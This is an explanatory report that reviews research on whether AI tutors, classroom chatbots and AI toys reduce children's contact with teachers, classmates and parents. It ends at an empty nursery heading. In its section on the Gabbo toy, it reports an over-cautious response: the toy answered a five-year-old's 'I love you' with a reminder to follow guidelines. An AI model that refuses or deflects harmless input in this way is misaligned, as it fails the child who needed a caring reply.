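A 2009 television study by Christakis and colleagues gives some support for a real effect. It compared days when a child heard a lot of television with days when the same child heard little, so lasting differences between families can't explain the result. Adults spoke 770 fewer words for each extra hour of television, compared with 397 fewer in the Australian study. Bad days could still explain some of the drop, since adults may then talk less and also leave the television on for longer.

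According to the Telethon Kids Institute, the measure included sound from screens that parents were watching near the child, so even a causal link would not show that children's own screen use was responsible. The researchers also did not record what was on the screens. Marina Bazhydai, a developmental psychologist at Lancaster University, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at screen time and parent-child talk* (2024) that good educational content might make up for some of the lost contact.

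### How a recorder would class a toy's voice

Unlike cartoons, AI toys wait for an answer, which creates a new problem for the recorder. LENA's *TV / Electronic Sound* groups speech from talking toys and smart speakers with television, so a toy's replies should not count as an adult's. It also puts a grandmother on a video call in this category, so the recorder would miss real contact with her. But the software often gets electronic voices wrong. Cristia and colleagues found that it labelled only 19% of electronic speech as clear electronic sound, and mistook between 5% and 6% for a nearby adult and about 4% for another child.

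If the software mistakes a television voice for an adult's, it counts a false conversational turn only when the child happens to speak at the right moment. A toy speaks just after the child has spoken, so almost every such mistake could add a false turn. The software also counts what the child says to the toy among the child's sounds, whether or not it mistakes the toy for an adult. A family could therefore talk less with one another while the recorder showed a more talkative child and hardly any drop in turns. The software could also undercount family conversation if it discards parents' words as overlap when they talk over the toy.

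BabyHuBERT doesn't solve this, because all four of its labels are for people. Researchers could match the toy's log to the recording to find exactly when the toy was speaking, and have people listen to a sample of the rest.

### What an adequate trial would need

Even with better recordings, families who use a device may differ from those who don't, for example because the parents are more tired or the children more talkative. Researchers therefore need to assign the device at random, so that both groups contain similar numbers of such parents and children. In schools, they should assign whole classes or whole schools. If only half of a class used a program, the teacher might spend the time it saved with the other half. The pupils using it would then seem to lose contact with the teacher that they might have kept if the whole class had used it. The comparison group should carry on as usual,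 with whatever screens and worksheets it already has. A third group could get a similar toy that doesn't converse, to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a new toy.

The trial also has to measure contact with people as an outcome, in the same way in every group. At home, it has to cover the whole day, since a conversation lost at four o'clock may take place at supper instead. In a classroom, it has to record how many questions children ask classmates and the teacher, and what share of all their questions these make up. A trial of whether software replaces staff would have to assign whole schools and follow their hiring for years.

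Such a trial would need many families because talk varies so much between children. The Australian three-year-olds averaged 734 turns, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 404. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall, or 73 turns, from one recording day per child, researchers would need about 480 families in each group (using the standard formula, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (404 ÷ 73)²). Detecting a fall of 194 turns would take only about 70 per group. Recording each child on several days, including some before the device arrives, would reduce both numbers.

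Follow-up matters because early use may not be typical. A child can be absorbed in a new toy for a week and lose interest within a month, whereas the habit of asking a chatbot before a teacher might take a school year to form. Researchers would want recordings from the first weeks, after several months, and again after taking the device away, to see whether the child goes back to asking people.

Random assignment is feasible in ordinary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools to chat with either human tutors or an AI whose messages a human tutor checked. Pupils in the AI group solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% in the human-tutor group. The trial measured learning outcomes, so it doesn't show whether either group later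 asked their own teachers or classmates for help more or less often.

### How many studies have measured contact

That focus on learning is typical. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review for Stanford's SCALE Initiative, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) began with 818 papers collected by October 2025. They judged that 20 gave strong causal evidence, meaning that the researchers had assigned people at random or built a careful comparison group. About 35% of the 20 covered maths skills and 15% covered social-emotional outcomes such as empathy and self-regulation.

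The review's summaries mention a measure of contact or classroom talk for four of the 20 studies, and none of those four tested a chatbot for pupils. Two, both led by Dora Demszky, tested automated feedback to teachers on their teaching. Teachers' share of the talking fell by 5% in one, and pupils' talking time did not detectably change in the other. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2018) tested smart glasses that showed teachers which pupils were struggling with a tutoring program, but did not test the program itself. Teachers given the glasses spent more time with pupils who had started out behind.

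Only Ferman, Lima and Riva (2021) compared contact in schools where pupils used an AI tool with contact in schools where they didn't. In their trial of about 19,000 Brazilian pupils, software gave feedback on essays, and teachers with access to it discussed more essays individually with their pupils. Defenders of AI learning devices would predict this result, but it covers only one kind of conversation and a tool that predates ChatGPT.

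The count of four may be slightly low, because a study could have recorded contact without the review mentioning it. The review also left out the older adaptive practice programs and drew mostly on preprints, so it would have missed some work in psychology and education journals. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) reports a similar gap from a separate search. Boston Children's Hospital's Digital Wellness Lab examined more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI, and only about 5% explored relationships and attachment.

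The research covers the youngest children least. Fesler and colleagues found 14 strong studies of students' own use of AI, seven in universities and seven in high schools, so none involved children of the age that talking toys are made for.

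## Contact with teachers and classmates at school

*When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a chatbot changes classroom talk. The researchers followed six English classes at a public middle school in South Korea as pupils wrote with the help of a chatbot tutor called WriteAid. The study covers only one school, but the researchers could watch the teacher, the confident pupils and the quiet ones in the same room, which surveys and large trials rarely allow.

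### A writing chatbot in six Korean classes

The 157 pupils were aged 13 and 14, in classes of about 26, and 133 of them agreed to share their data. Twice in 2024, each class spent about five 45-minute lessons writing a short English text, such as a 100-word paragraph about places to visit in their town. Pupils could type a sentence in Korean, English or a mixture, and WriteAid helped them turn it into correct English. At the teacher's request, it gave hints instead of answers. For example, if a pupil left out the subject of a sentence, it might suggest adding "you" and looking at how the sentence changed. WriteAid's language models are much weaker than current ones, but this probably affects the quality of the hints more than whom a shy pupil prefers to ask.

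The pupils sent 14,863 messages over ten lessons, an average of about 11 per pupil per lesson, or roughly 290 per lesson in a class of 26. No teacher could answer six questions a minute for 45 minutes, so most of these messages can't have replaced questions to the teacher. Pupils often sent another attempt at the same sentence or told the chatbot that they didn't know, so many of the messages weren't questions.

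One of the researchers watched three lessons to see how talk in the classroom changed. Privacy rules forbade recording, so the observer took notes, and the team later interviewed the teacher. Before WriteAid, the teacher had answered simple questions about spelling or articles one by one. Afterwards, the teacher could tell pupils to try the chatbot and reported having more time to walk round and check their progress, as defenders of AI in schools predict. But pupils often went to the teacher first, even with questions the chatbot could easily handle, and the teacher had to keep sending them back. Some functional displacement therefore happened because an adult told pupils to use the chatbot, whereas critics and defenders both assume that children turn to a machine because it is easier to ask.

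Not every pupil got the extra time. In each lesson, four or five pupils out of 26 took up most of the teacher's attention by asking one question after another. Quieter pupils used the chatbot instead, and according to the teacher, those who had asked few questions before now asked even fewer. Some of them may have got help with problems they would otherwise have kept to themselves. But a pupil who speaks to the teacher only twice a week loses half that contact when one question goes to a chatbot. A class average could easily hide this loss, because talkative pupils might be getting more of the teacher's time.

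When the same question kept coming up, the teacher used to pause the writing and explain the point to the whole class, which also helped pupils who never asked anything. Once pupils were taking many of their questions to WriteAid, the teacher found it harder to spot common mistakes and time these short lessons. So when one child asks a chatbot, the others may miss some teaching.

Looking at pupils' work on the screen did not make up for this. In the autumn, pupils wrote 632 sentences with WriteAid's help, and even the weakest pupils got 86.2% of theirs grammatically correct. Two to three weeks later, they wrote on the same topic in a test, without the chatbot or the teacher. High performers correctly reproduced 65.8% of their AI-assisted sentences, middle performers 37.8% and low performers 14.0%.

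Part of that gap arises because Myung and colleagues grouped pupils by their marks on the same test, and pupils who reproduced few correct sentences were likely to get low marks. The study also had no comparison class, so nobody knows how much the weaker pupils would have remembered after working with a teacher or a dictionary. Still, a teacher who saw a correct sentence on a weak pupil's screen would have learned little about what that pupil could write alone.

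Weaker pupils also got more frustrated with the chatbot. Myung and colleagues read the messages of five low performers and five high performers and counted expressions of confusion or annoyance. Low performers averaged 11.4 per writing session and high performers 3.8. Most often, a struggling pupil answered one hint after another with "I don't know". The researchers suggest that these pupils grew discouraged as unanswered questions piled up, or were running out of time and wanted a direct answer.

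The researchers did not observe the classes before they started using WriteAid, so any comparison with ordinary lessons relies on the teacher's memory. The researchers also built WriteAid, which gave them a reason to see it favourably. This makes their unflattering findings about quiet pupils somewhat more credible.

### Where a teacher's saved time goes

In *Teachers, Computer Tutors, and Teaching* (1994), Janet Schofield and colleagues studied US high-school classes that used an early adaptive practice program for geometry proofs. Pupils thought their teacher gave better help than the program, yet they preferred the lessons that used it. The researchers attributed this to the program adding to the teacher's help without replacing it. While the class worked at the computers, the teacher could go to whoever was stuck, and slower pupils got more attention than in ordinary lessons.

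In the Korean classes, much of the teacher's attention went to the pupils who asked for it most, possibly because the teacher had no other way of knowing whom to visit. Kenneth Holstein's smart glasses steered teachers towards pupils who had started out behind by displaying symbols above the heads of those who were struggling. WriteAid had nothing similar. Myung and colleagues now recommend a live display of common errors, with an alert when a pupil is relying too heavily on the chatbot. They haven't tested it, and a Korean writing lesson differs from an American maths lesson in many other ways.

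Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 806 US teachers of grades 6 to 12 for the Center for Democracy and Technology report *Hand in Hand*, and 55% agreed that AI gives teachers more time to interact directly with students. The share was about a third among teachers who used AI for few purposes and about three quarters among those who used it for many. Teachers who find that AI saves time probably go on to use it more, so this difference doesn't show that heavier use would give other teachers more time. AI also takes up teachers' time. In the same survey, 71% said that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether students had done their own work.

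Most programs take up little time. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive practice program, with 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5 (roughly ages 6 to 10) at 63 schools in England. In each school, some year groups used the program while others carried on as usual. Pupils given the program made one additional month's progress in maths, and those eligible for free school meals made two additional months' progress.

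The recommended use was 45 to 60 minutes a week, or 3% to 4% of a 25-hour school week. Half an hour would be 2%. Even if the program replaced all individual attention from the teacher for an hour a week, the average pupil in a class of 30 would lose only about two minutes of it, since the teacher's hour would be divided among all of them. Pupils could lose more talk with classmates, because fifteen pairs can talk at once but a teacher can hold only one conversation at a time.

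The effect on contact also depends on what pupils would otherwise have done in those minutes. Schools used Maths-Whizz on top of their usual maths teaching, so any contact it displaced probably came from another part of the day. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in which pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee used Khan Academy with the Khanmigo tutor during existing daily remedial maths sessions. Struggling pupils may get the most help from adults in such sessions, so the same number of minutes could displace more contact.

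*One Click Away* reports that pupils assigned to use Khan Academy gained 1.3 national percentile ranks per term in maths. Pupils probably asked Khan Academy's chatbot, Khanmigo, few questions that they would otherwise have asked adults. Press summaries listed in EdWorkingPapers' *Student Opinion Scale* describe pupils who rarely engaged with it and largely stopped using it when it withheld answers.

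WriteAid withheld answers too, yet the Korean pupils sent it thousands of messages, and more in the autumn than in the spring. They were using it in class for a writing task with a deadline, and the teacher kept telling them to try it, which may explain much of the difference. If so, the number of questions pupils send a classroom chatbot depends heavily on what the teacher asks them to do with it, and a teacher who wants to hear certain questions can tell pupils to take them to a person.

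### Whether pupils feel less connected to their teachers

Laird and colleagues also surveyed 1,030 US high-school students (grades 9 to 12) online between June and August 2025. Half agreed that using AI in class left them feeling "less connected to my teacher". The press has also reported a figure of 56%, but that applies only to students who said their school used AI in four to six of the ways the survey listed.

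| Ways the school uses AI, according to the student | Number of students | Feels less connected to their teacher | Would rather work with AI than a teacher when they don't understand something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 338 | 46% | 25% |
| 2–3 | 355 | 48% | 38% |
| 4–6 | 337 | 56% | 52% |
| All students | 1,030 | 50% | 38% |

Feeling less connected is not the same as having less contact, and students had to guess how they would feel without AI. The result may also be somewhat too high, because students were asked whether they agreed with a negative statement, and people tend to agree with survey statements.

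It is also unclear which AI the students had in mind, because the survey covered teachers' own uses, such as marking and preparing lessons, as well as tools for students. In the same survey, 49% of students agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing their job. A student who suspects that software marked their essay may feel less connected to the teacher even if they have never asked a chatbot a question. That would harm the relationship without displacing contact with the teacher.

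Even among students who reported no more than one use of AI at school, 46% agreed. If AI in class were making teachers seem distant, agreement should be much lower where AI is hardly used. A single use may be enough to have this effect, but more likely, many students were giving their opinion of AI in general. Agreement does rise by ten points from the group with the least AI use to the group with the most, and with about 340 students in each, a gap that large would seldom arise by chance. But schools that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways, such as having larger classes.

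The final column comes closer to measuring functional displacement, and it rises much more steeply. Twice as many students preferred AI to a teacher in the heaviest group as in the lightest. Those in the heaviest group may have learned this preference at school, or students who like AI may notice more of it around them. The overall figure of 38% is probably not peculiar to one survey, because it matches the share of 16- and 17-year-olds who told Common Sense Media that they would turn first to a chatbot for help with schoolwork. But students may not act on a stated preference. The younger Korean pupils often asked the teacher even with a chatbot open in front of them.

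In the survey, 57% of students with a formal plan for special education or for adjustments at school felt less connected to their teacher when using AI in class, compared with 46% of other students. Many students with disabilities depend on adults at school for more than lessons, so researchers measuring contact should look at them separately.

Teachers could be right that AI gives them more time for students, even if students are also right to feel distant from them. A teacher with ten spare minutes may spend them with the same five talkative pupils, as in Korea, while the other twenty-one speak to the teacher less. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to record how much time teachers spend with each pupil in classes with and without AI.

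### Questions that used to go to classmates

In the Korean lessons, pupils asked WriteAid many of the questions they used to ask stronger classmates. The observer found that pupils talked little to each other overall. Myung and colleagues think both pupils lose when a question goes to WriteAid instead of a classmate, because the weaker pupil has to put a difficulty into words before a classmate can help, and the classmate understands the grammar better by explaining it.

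The teacher had been sending simple questions to the chatbot, which may have encouraged the habit. Pupils also had their own reasons to prefer the chatbot to a classmate, who would have to stop work to help and might remember who had needed it. The chatbot was also available at any moment, which matters in a timed lesson. Pupils who would rather not interrupt a friend probably get more help this way than before, and quiet pupils may get more than they did from the teacher.

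WriteAid also gave pupils something new to talk about. Some compared the replies they had received, argued for the more useful ones and worked out together how to use them. Nobody counted these conversations, so they may have made up for only a small part of the lost ones. They also give pupils practice in judging answers critically rather than in explaining grammar to each other.

Interviews with older students suggest that AI may also make students less willing to help their classmates. Irene Hou and colleagues, in *"All Roads Lead to ChatGPT"* (2025), spoke to 17 US undergraduates, some of whom described students sending a classmate's question to AI instead of answering it themselves. Some felt more isolated as a result. These were adults who had to seek each other out, whereas a class of 13-year-olds sits together every day, so the finding only hints at what to look for in schools. Researchers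 who map which pupils ask each other for help could also ask how the friend responded, including whether they suggested trying the chatbot.

The loss may depend partly on giving each pupil a separate chat. If three pupils shared one chatbot and had to agree on what to type, they might explain to each other what they didn't understand before typing a question, and then decide together whether to believe the reply. Or the most confident pupil might take over the keyboard while the others watched. Myung and colleagues recommend tools that get pupils to discuss and criticise AI's replies together, but WriteAid wasn't designed for that, and their study can't show which would happen.

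### When software stands in for staff

In all these classrooms, the teacher stayed. The critics' other fear is that schools will use software to employ fewer people.

Alpha School, a private US network that began in Austin, Texas, is probably the best-known attempt to run a school without conventional teaching. Pupils learn academic subjects from adaptive software for about two hours a day. Adults, whom the school calls guides, motivate and coach them and run workshops on practical and social skills for much of the remaining time. Pupils might even talk with adults more than they would in a conventional school, depending on how many guides there are and what happens in the workshops.

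Alpha also complicates Korchevskyi's prediction that only wealthier children will have human teachers, because its fee-paying parents are buying both software-led lessons and adult attention. A public school that copied the two hours of software without paying for enough adults in the afternoon would offer something quite different. Alpha's test results could not show how such a school would do, because the families who choose Alpha and can pay for it are not typical.

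England plans to provide AI tutoring for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils, but Schools Week reported that it was unclear how involved human teachers would be. In the same article, Cat Scutt of the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body, called introducing AI tutoring effectively and safely "incredibly complex". She thought it could make a difference to disadvantaged pupils if done well, and that developing the tools with teachers would make success more likely.

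An AI tutor may displace nobody if the pupil has no human tutor. But until 2024 England subsidised human tutoring through the National Tutoring Programme. Under the new plan, pupils could lose time with a person if the government would otherwise have revived that programme, but not if it would otherwise have offered no extra help. The government's promise to complement classroom teaching doesn't settle which applies, because a scheme could keep every teacher in post and still replace human tutors the state might otherwise have funded.

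Recent research suggests that the choice between AI and human tutors matters for learning as well as contact. In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported a study in which AI taught maths quickly and mostly accurately, but less effectively than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported that the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, and that the researchers warned that evidence for AI tutors was "lacking" even as the government planned to introduce them.

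*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes a separate experiment at the University of Cambridge. About 150 students at an English sixth-form college were offered eight maths questions that were meant to be too hard for them. Each student was randomly assigned help from a human teacher, a simplified version of the AI tutor Khanmigo or the open internet. They could attempt as many questions as they liked and use the help however they wanted. Afterwards they chose how difficult they would want future questions to be.

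东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua news report, describes a study in which students aged 16 to 18 worked on problems with a teacher, an AI or a search engine with its AI features switched off. They worked in two 20-minute rounds, and both the teacher and the AI gave hints instead of answers. Students with the teacher solved the most problems, and their ratings of how hard the questions were fell the most between rounds. Students with the AI reported putting more effort into the second round than students with the teacher did. The three groups were about equally willing to take on hard questions afterwards.

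The groups differed most clearly in stress. After the task, 5.8% of students felt stressed in the teacher's group, 19.2% in the AI group and 32% in the search group. Each group had roughly 50 students, so these percentages represent about 3, 10 and 16 people, and the exact gaps are uncertain. But the order is what one would expect if the AI tutor provides part of what a person does. Students who would otherwise have had a teacher with them lose out by using the AI tutor, while those who would have searched the web alone probably benefit.

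Megan Ennion, who led the study, told reporters that AI seems to help students keep going, while teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting their guidance. The Korean pupils who kept typing "I don't know" needed someone to notice their confusion. *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the paper, suggests that human tutors may be better at motivating and challenging students, or that machines may simply offer a different kind of support. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it covered only one college and a single sitting. The comparison also favours people because it uses one-to-one human help, which few state schools can offer to everyone. In the UK trial by Google and Eedi, the AI group did slightly better than the human-tutor group on later problems, but a human tutor was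 checking the AI's messages.

Pupils may need a person to get them to use an AI tutor at all. The National Student Support Accelerator (2026), a Stanford programme that studies tutoring, describes the evidence on AI-only tutoring as still emerging and cites a study in which 40% to 47% of students never logged in. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes trials with 355 American pupils in grades 1 to 5, who used an AI reading tutor alone or with a human tutor's support. The human tutors encouraged the children and got to know them, fixed technical problems and set rules for the group.

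The pupils who struggle most may have the most to lose if a school removes human tutors. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles Based on Student Needs*, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, cites preliminary evidence that lower-performing students benefit more than others from having human tutors as well as software. A school that cut support staff to pay for an AI tutor could therefore appear to save money while the children it was meant to help stopped logging in.

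## Talk and play between young children and adults at home and in nursery

Teachers usually stay in the room while pupils use a device, but a parent who sees a three-year-old chatting happily to a toy may go and cook supper. How much contact a young child loses therefore depends heavily on what adults do once the device is on, which researchers have only begun to study. Most have watched children play or read with a device for a few minutes. Such sessions can show how good a partner the device is, but not whom it replaces.

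### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

For the project AI in the Early Years, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo at children's centres in London. They focused on children from disadvantaged areas. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. The sessions lasted 6 to 15 minutes, according to the recruitment site AcademicJobs, so the researchers observed between about one and a half and three and a half hours of play in total. They also consulted 19 leaders of children's charities and early-years practitioners, 39 of whom answered a survey, according to the same site.

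Gabbo was poor at pretend play. In the University of Cambridge account, a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, and it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. An adult would probably have pretended to shake the box and guessed what was inside. The toy also had difficulty taking turns. It sometimes didn't respond when children interrupted, and several became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to be listening.

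Gabbo also responded badly when children expressed their feelings. When a five-year-old said "I love you", its answer included the words "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot." Goodacre fears that children who tell a toy how they feel, instead of a grown-up, may not get comfort from either.

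Better technology will probably fix some of these faults. Mishearing is a speech recognition problem, and the reply about guidelines looks like the result of a clumsy safety rule. *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys* dates the sessions to spring 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then. But the faults may also have limited how much the toys displaced contact with people, because a child who can't get a toy to respond properly has a reason to turn back to an adult. A toy that played along and unwrapped the imaginary present would be a better playmate, and it might take up more of the time children now spend playing with people.

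The children did not seem to want the toy to replace anyone. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the team's paper on the observations, found that they wanted to include others in the play and that the toy worked poorly when they did. Dezeen (2026) reported that Gabbo "blocked" social and pretend play. It may have, but the study had no comparison toy, so nobody knows how much the same children would have pretended with an ordinary teddy bear.

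CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from a Cambridge research centre that Gibson co-directs, describes the project as the first systematic study of how these toys influence development. A single short session can't show such an influence, and the researchers didn't measure how much the children talked with adults before they met the toy or in the weeks after. The toy was also new to the children who hugged it and said they loved it. *A super-duper awesome pet* itself recommends studies that follow children over time.

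For *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys*, the Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies of generative AI toys for children of five and under among 346 results from four databases. The seven studies covered teaching children about AI, toy design and users' experiences of the toys. The review found little to no evidence on children's development, education or mental health.

### When a machine reads the story

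Researchers have better evidence on a narrower activity, reading a story aloud. In dialogic reading, an adult stops to ask what might happen next and responds to the child's answer. Children understand more and learn more words this way than when they only listen. Ying Xu has run several experiments to test whether a machine can read with children in this way.

*Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested a smart speaker on children aged three to six. The speaker read a story, paused to ask nine questions, sorted each answer into one of a few categories and chose a reply to match. Other children heard the story from an adult who asked questions. A second experiment, *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022), compared four conditions, varying whether the agent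 or an adult read the story and whether the reader asked questions. Both experiments used technology older than today's chatbots.

*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* reports a trial in which children learning English as a foreign language either read an interactive e-book with a large language model or shared a book with a parent.

| Study | Children | Partners compared | Understanding of the story | Children's talk |
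|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2021 | 90, aged 3–6 | Smart speaker or adult | About equal | Easier to make out with the speaker; fuller, more varied and more relevant with the adult |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | 117, aged 3–6 | Agent or adult, with or without questions | Better with questions, from agent or adult | Questions brought more talk about the story and less about other things |
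| *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* | 67, aged 5–8 | Language model or parent | Better with the AI | Patterns differed between the AI and parents |

Xu has also found benefits outside storybooks. In an earlier study with Mark Warschauer, talking about science with a character in an animated video helped children learn scientific words.

The "about equal" result is uncertain because the 2022 experiment had only roughly 29 children in each of its four conditions. By a rough calculation that ignores statistical adjustments, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller advantage for the adult.

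The adults in Xu's experiments were also not the children's own parents. *The effects of interactive reading on young children’s narrative abilities*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled studies of how well children tell stories after interactive reading. The average benefit was 0.60 standard deviations when parents read with the children and 0.46 when researchers did. The confidence intervals overlap heavily and the studies differ in other ways, so parents may have no real advantage. Still, evidence that a machine does as well as a researcher doesn't show that it does as well as a parent.

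The trial with parents does not settle the comparison in the AI's favour, because the AI had been built to question children and guide their answers in English, while parents read as they ordinarily do, possibly in a language they spoke less well. The children who read with AI also did no better than the others at learning vocabulary or retelling the story, either straight afterwards or later.

### Why equal comprehension doesn't settle the dispute

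If a smart speaker that asks good questions does teach a story as well as an adult, defenders of the devices can argue that they help children whose parents work in the evenings or read without asking questions. Xu and colleagues note that parents often lack the time or skill for guided conversation, or assume that listening is enough. For these children, the fair comparison is with a story without questions or no story at all, and the device does better than either.

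Critics can use the same finding. If a child remembers the plot equally well whether a parent or a machine reads the story, a tired parent has less reason to read, and the child's memory of the plot won't show what else was lost. If the machine were a poor substitute, parents would have a reason to take over again. A machine that does better on the part of reading that tests measure may therefore more readily replace parents in the untested parts too.

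Children's own talk is one of those parts. In the 2021 experiment, children gave the adult longer answers with more varied words than they gave the smart speaker, and the gap was wider for questions that required them to predict or infer something. They spoke more clearly to the smart speaker, perhaps because it couldn't respond to nods or pointing, and that is useful practice. Xu and colleagues also describe a treasure hunt run by other researchers, in which children gave an adult more information than they gave a voice assistant. A child who follows the story equally well with a device may still get less practice in the language needed to explain something to another person.

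In the 2022 experiment, a drop in talk unrelated to the story counted as a benefit, and it probably does help children understand the story. But a child who breaks off to say that Grandma has a dog like that is starting a conversation, which a parent can follow. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024), Xu calls such child-driven talk the "active ingredient" of development and says that AI still falls short in encouraging it because even four-year-olds recognise that AI doesn't share their experiences. *When Kids Talk to Machines*, in *Nautilus*, similarly argues that children are built to learn from people who use language, not from language alone.

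A four-year-old whom the researchers call Sarah had just heard a story about a pink axolotl from a robot called ELLA, and she asked it to wait while she fetched her own toy axolotl. ELLA went on to its next question while she was out of the room. When she came back and held up the toy, the robot was talking over her, explaining the word "gumption".

### Four ways a device can change family talk

*ELLA* (2026) is among the few studies of a conversational device in ordinary homes. Ten children aged four to six kept the robot for eight days. Each of its stories taught a word that the parents had chosen, and ended with questions. The researchers had the robot's logs and recordings, and parents kept a daily diary of who started each session, who was present and whether anything carried over into the rest of the day. The children learned an average of 2.6 of their four words, but the study had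 no comparison group.

A device can reduce talk by occupying the child. ELLA occupied these children for an average of 1.4 hours in total, or about 11 minutes a day. The three-year-olds in the Australian recordings by Brushe and colleagues averaged 734 conversational turns a day, which is only about eight every 11 minutes. But a bedtime story contains far more talk than an average 11 minutes, so a child who used the robot instead of hearing a story would lose more.

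The Guardian's *‘My son genuinely believed it was real’* describes a father, Josh, who felt overwhelmed after listening to his four-year-old talk about Thomas the Tank Engine for 45 minutes and turned to ChatGPT for help. Josh might have been about to stop listening anyway, so whether his son lost any conversation with him depends on what Josh would have done without ChatGPT.

The device may take up the parent's time rather than the child's. Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, interviewed ten US parents with children aged 4 to 15. Some imagined that AI could help them join in family play, but they also feared less human interaction and doubted that they could manage their children's use. Earlier research that Oh and colleagues review found that managing children's technology gives parents extra work. While parents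 are adjusting settings or checking what a toy said, they are not talking to their child, even if the child is not using the toy. However, the interviews were about an imagined product, and nobody seems to have measured how long this work takes with a real one.

ELLA also interrupted what other people in the home were doing. It couldn't tell speakers apart and often misheard in a noisy room. Families responded by hushing siblings, asking them to play elsewhere or moving the robot from the living room to a bedroom. People in these homes therefore stopped talking to each other for a few minutes so that the child could use the robot. A log of the child's use would not show this, because some of the talk that stopped was between other family members.

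When ELLA's designers tried an early version of the robot in homes, children often answered a parent or researcher instead of the robot. The designers took this as a sign that children were uncomfortable with it, so they gave it brighter colours and a plush exterior, and let children choose its face. Children then directed more of their answers to the robot. The redesign was a sensible way to build a robot that children will talk to, but the shift was also functional displacement, because children were giving the robot answers they might earlier have given an adult.

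Devices can also give families something to talk about. When Sarah's parent read to her about a girl who kept trying to ride a bike and asked what that was called, Sarah answered, "Perseverance...and gumption!" Another child, Andrew, asked his father more questions after a story about giraffes. Device faults can also lead parents to join in. Dangol and colleagues cite research on voice assistants in which parents rephrased what a child had said when the device failed to understand. This help is also contact between parent and child, although much of it may consist of telling the child to speak up.

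Joint use may also improve learning. *We are stronger together* (2026) compared reading with only a robot to reading with a robot and a parent. Reading with both brought consistent benefits. Reading with only the robot improved children's mathematical language less, and the gains did not extend to numeracy. The study measured mathematical outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the parents and children went on to talk more at other times.

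According to the diaries, parents or siblings were present at most sessions with ELLA, and parents reported prompting 34 sessions, while children started 16. But the researchers had encouraged parents to aim for a story a day and asked them to write down what happened. Parents had also chosen the words themselves, so they were more likely to notice and use them. A family that buys a robot to keep a child busy doesn't have these reasons to stay in the room.

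### In place of a parent, or of a screen?

The toy makers' best argument is that their products take time from screens and not from parents. Dangol and colleagues note that companies market the toys as "screen-free companions", and the physician Dana Suskind, in *Are AI Toys Safe for Children?*, writes that the promise of enriching conversation can make them seem a healthy alternative to screen time. The argument has some merit. A child who talks to a toy is at least practising speech, and a toy that waits for the child can leave gaps for other people to talk, while a cartoon carries on whether or not anyone in the room is speaking.

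Suskind replies that the toys are essentially chatbots in a cuddly body, trained on vast amounts of unregulated text. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and that AI toys often break this rule. A doll has no lines of its own, so the child has to invent them or find somebody to help. A child whose toy supplies the lines may not need to do either.

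"Screen-free" describes a toy's hardware, not what the child gave up to play with it. In a poll cited by Common Sense Media, 23% of parents expected to use AI toys instead of screen time, which hardly supports the makers' claim. But the other 77% would not necessarily use the toys to replace time with their children.

The studies from 2026 that logged children's use don't fill this gap. *If My Toy Could Talk* collected 5,405 messages between children and their AI characters, but it used a web prototype at a workshop, where no parent was choosing between the toy, the television and a story. ELLA's logs came from homes, where parents kept a diary of who was present and why a child had skipped a day. The diary didn't ask what the child would otherwise have been doing, though the answers would have told us much more about displacement.

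Makers also offer apps that let parents follow a child's play from a distance by summarising what the child said and assessing the child's development. Common Sense Media says these assessments are frequently inaccurate and calls direct observation and conversation "irreplaceable". The ELLA researchers also recommend short summaries, so that parents can see progress without having to watch all the time. Sarah's parents, however, valued hearing her listen and answer correctly. A summary could give them something to ask her about at supper, but they might also listen to her less and feel there is nothing left to ask once they have read it.

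Even if the toys would help children who get little conversation, those children may not get them. In *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, early-years workers worried that only families who could afford the toys would benefit. Those families may also be able to pay for books, outings or a childminder, in which case their children have more contact with people to lose.

### In nursery

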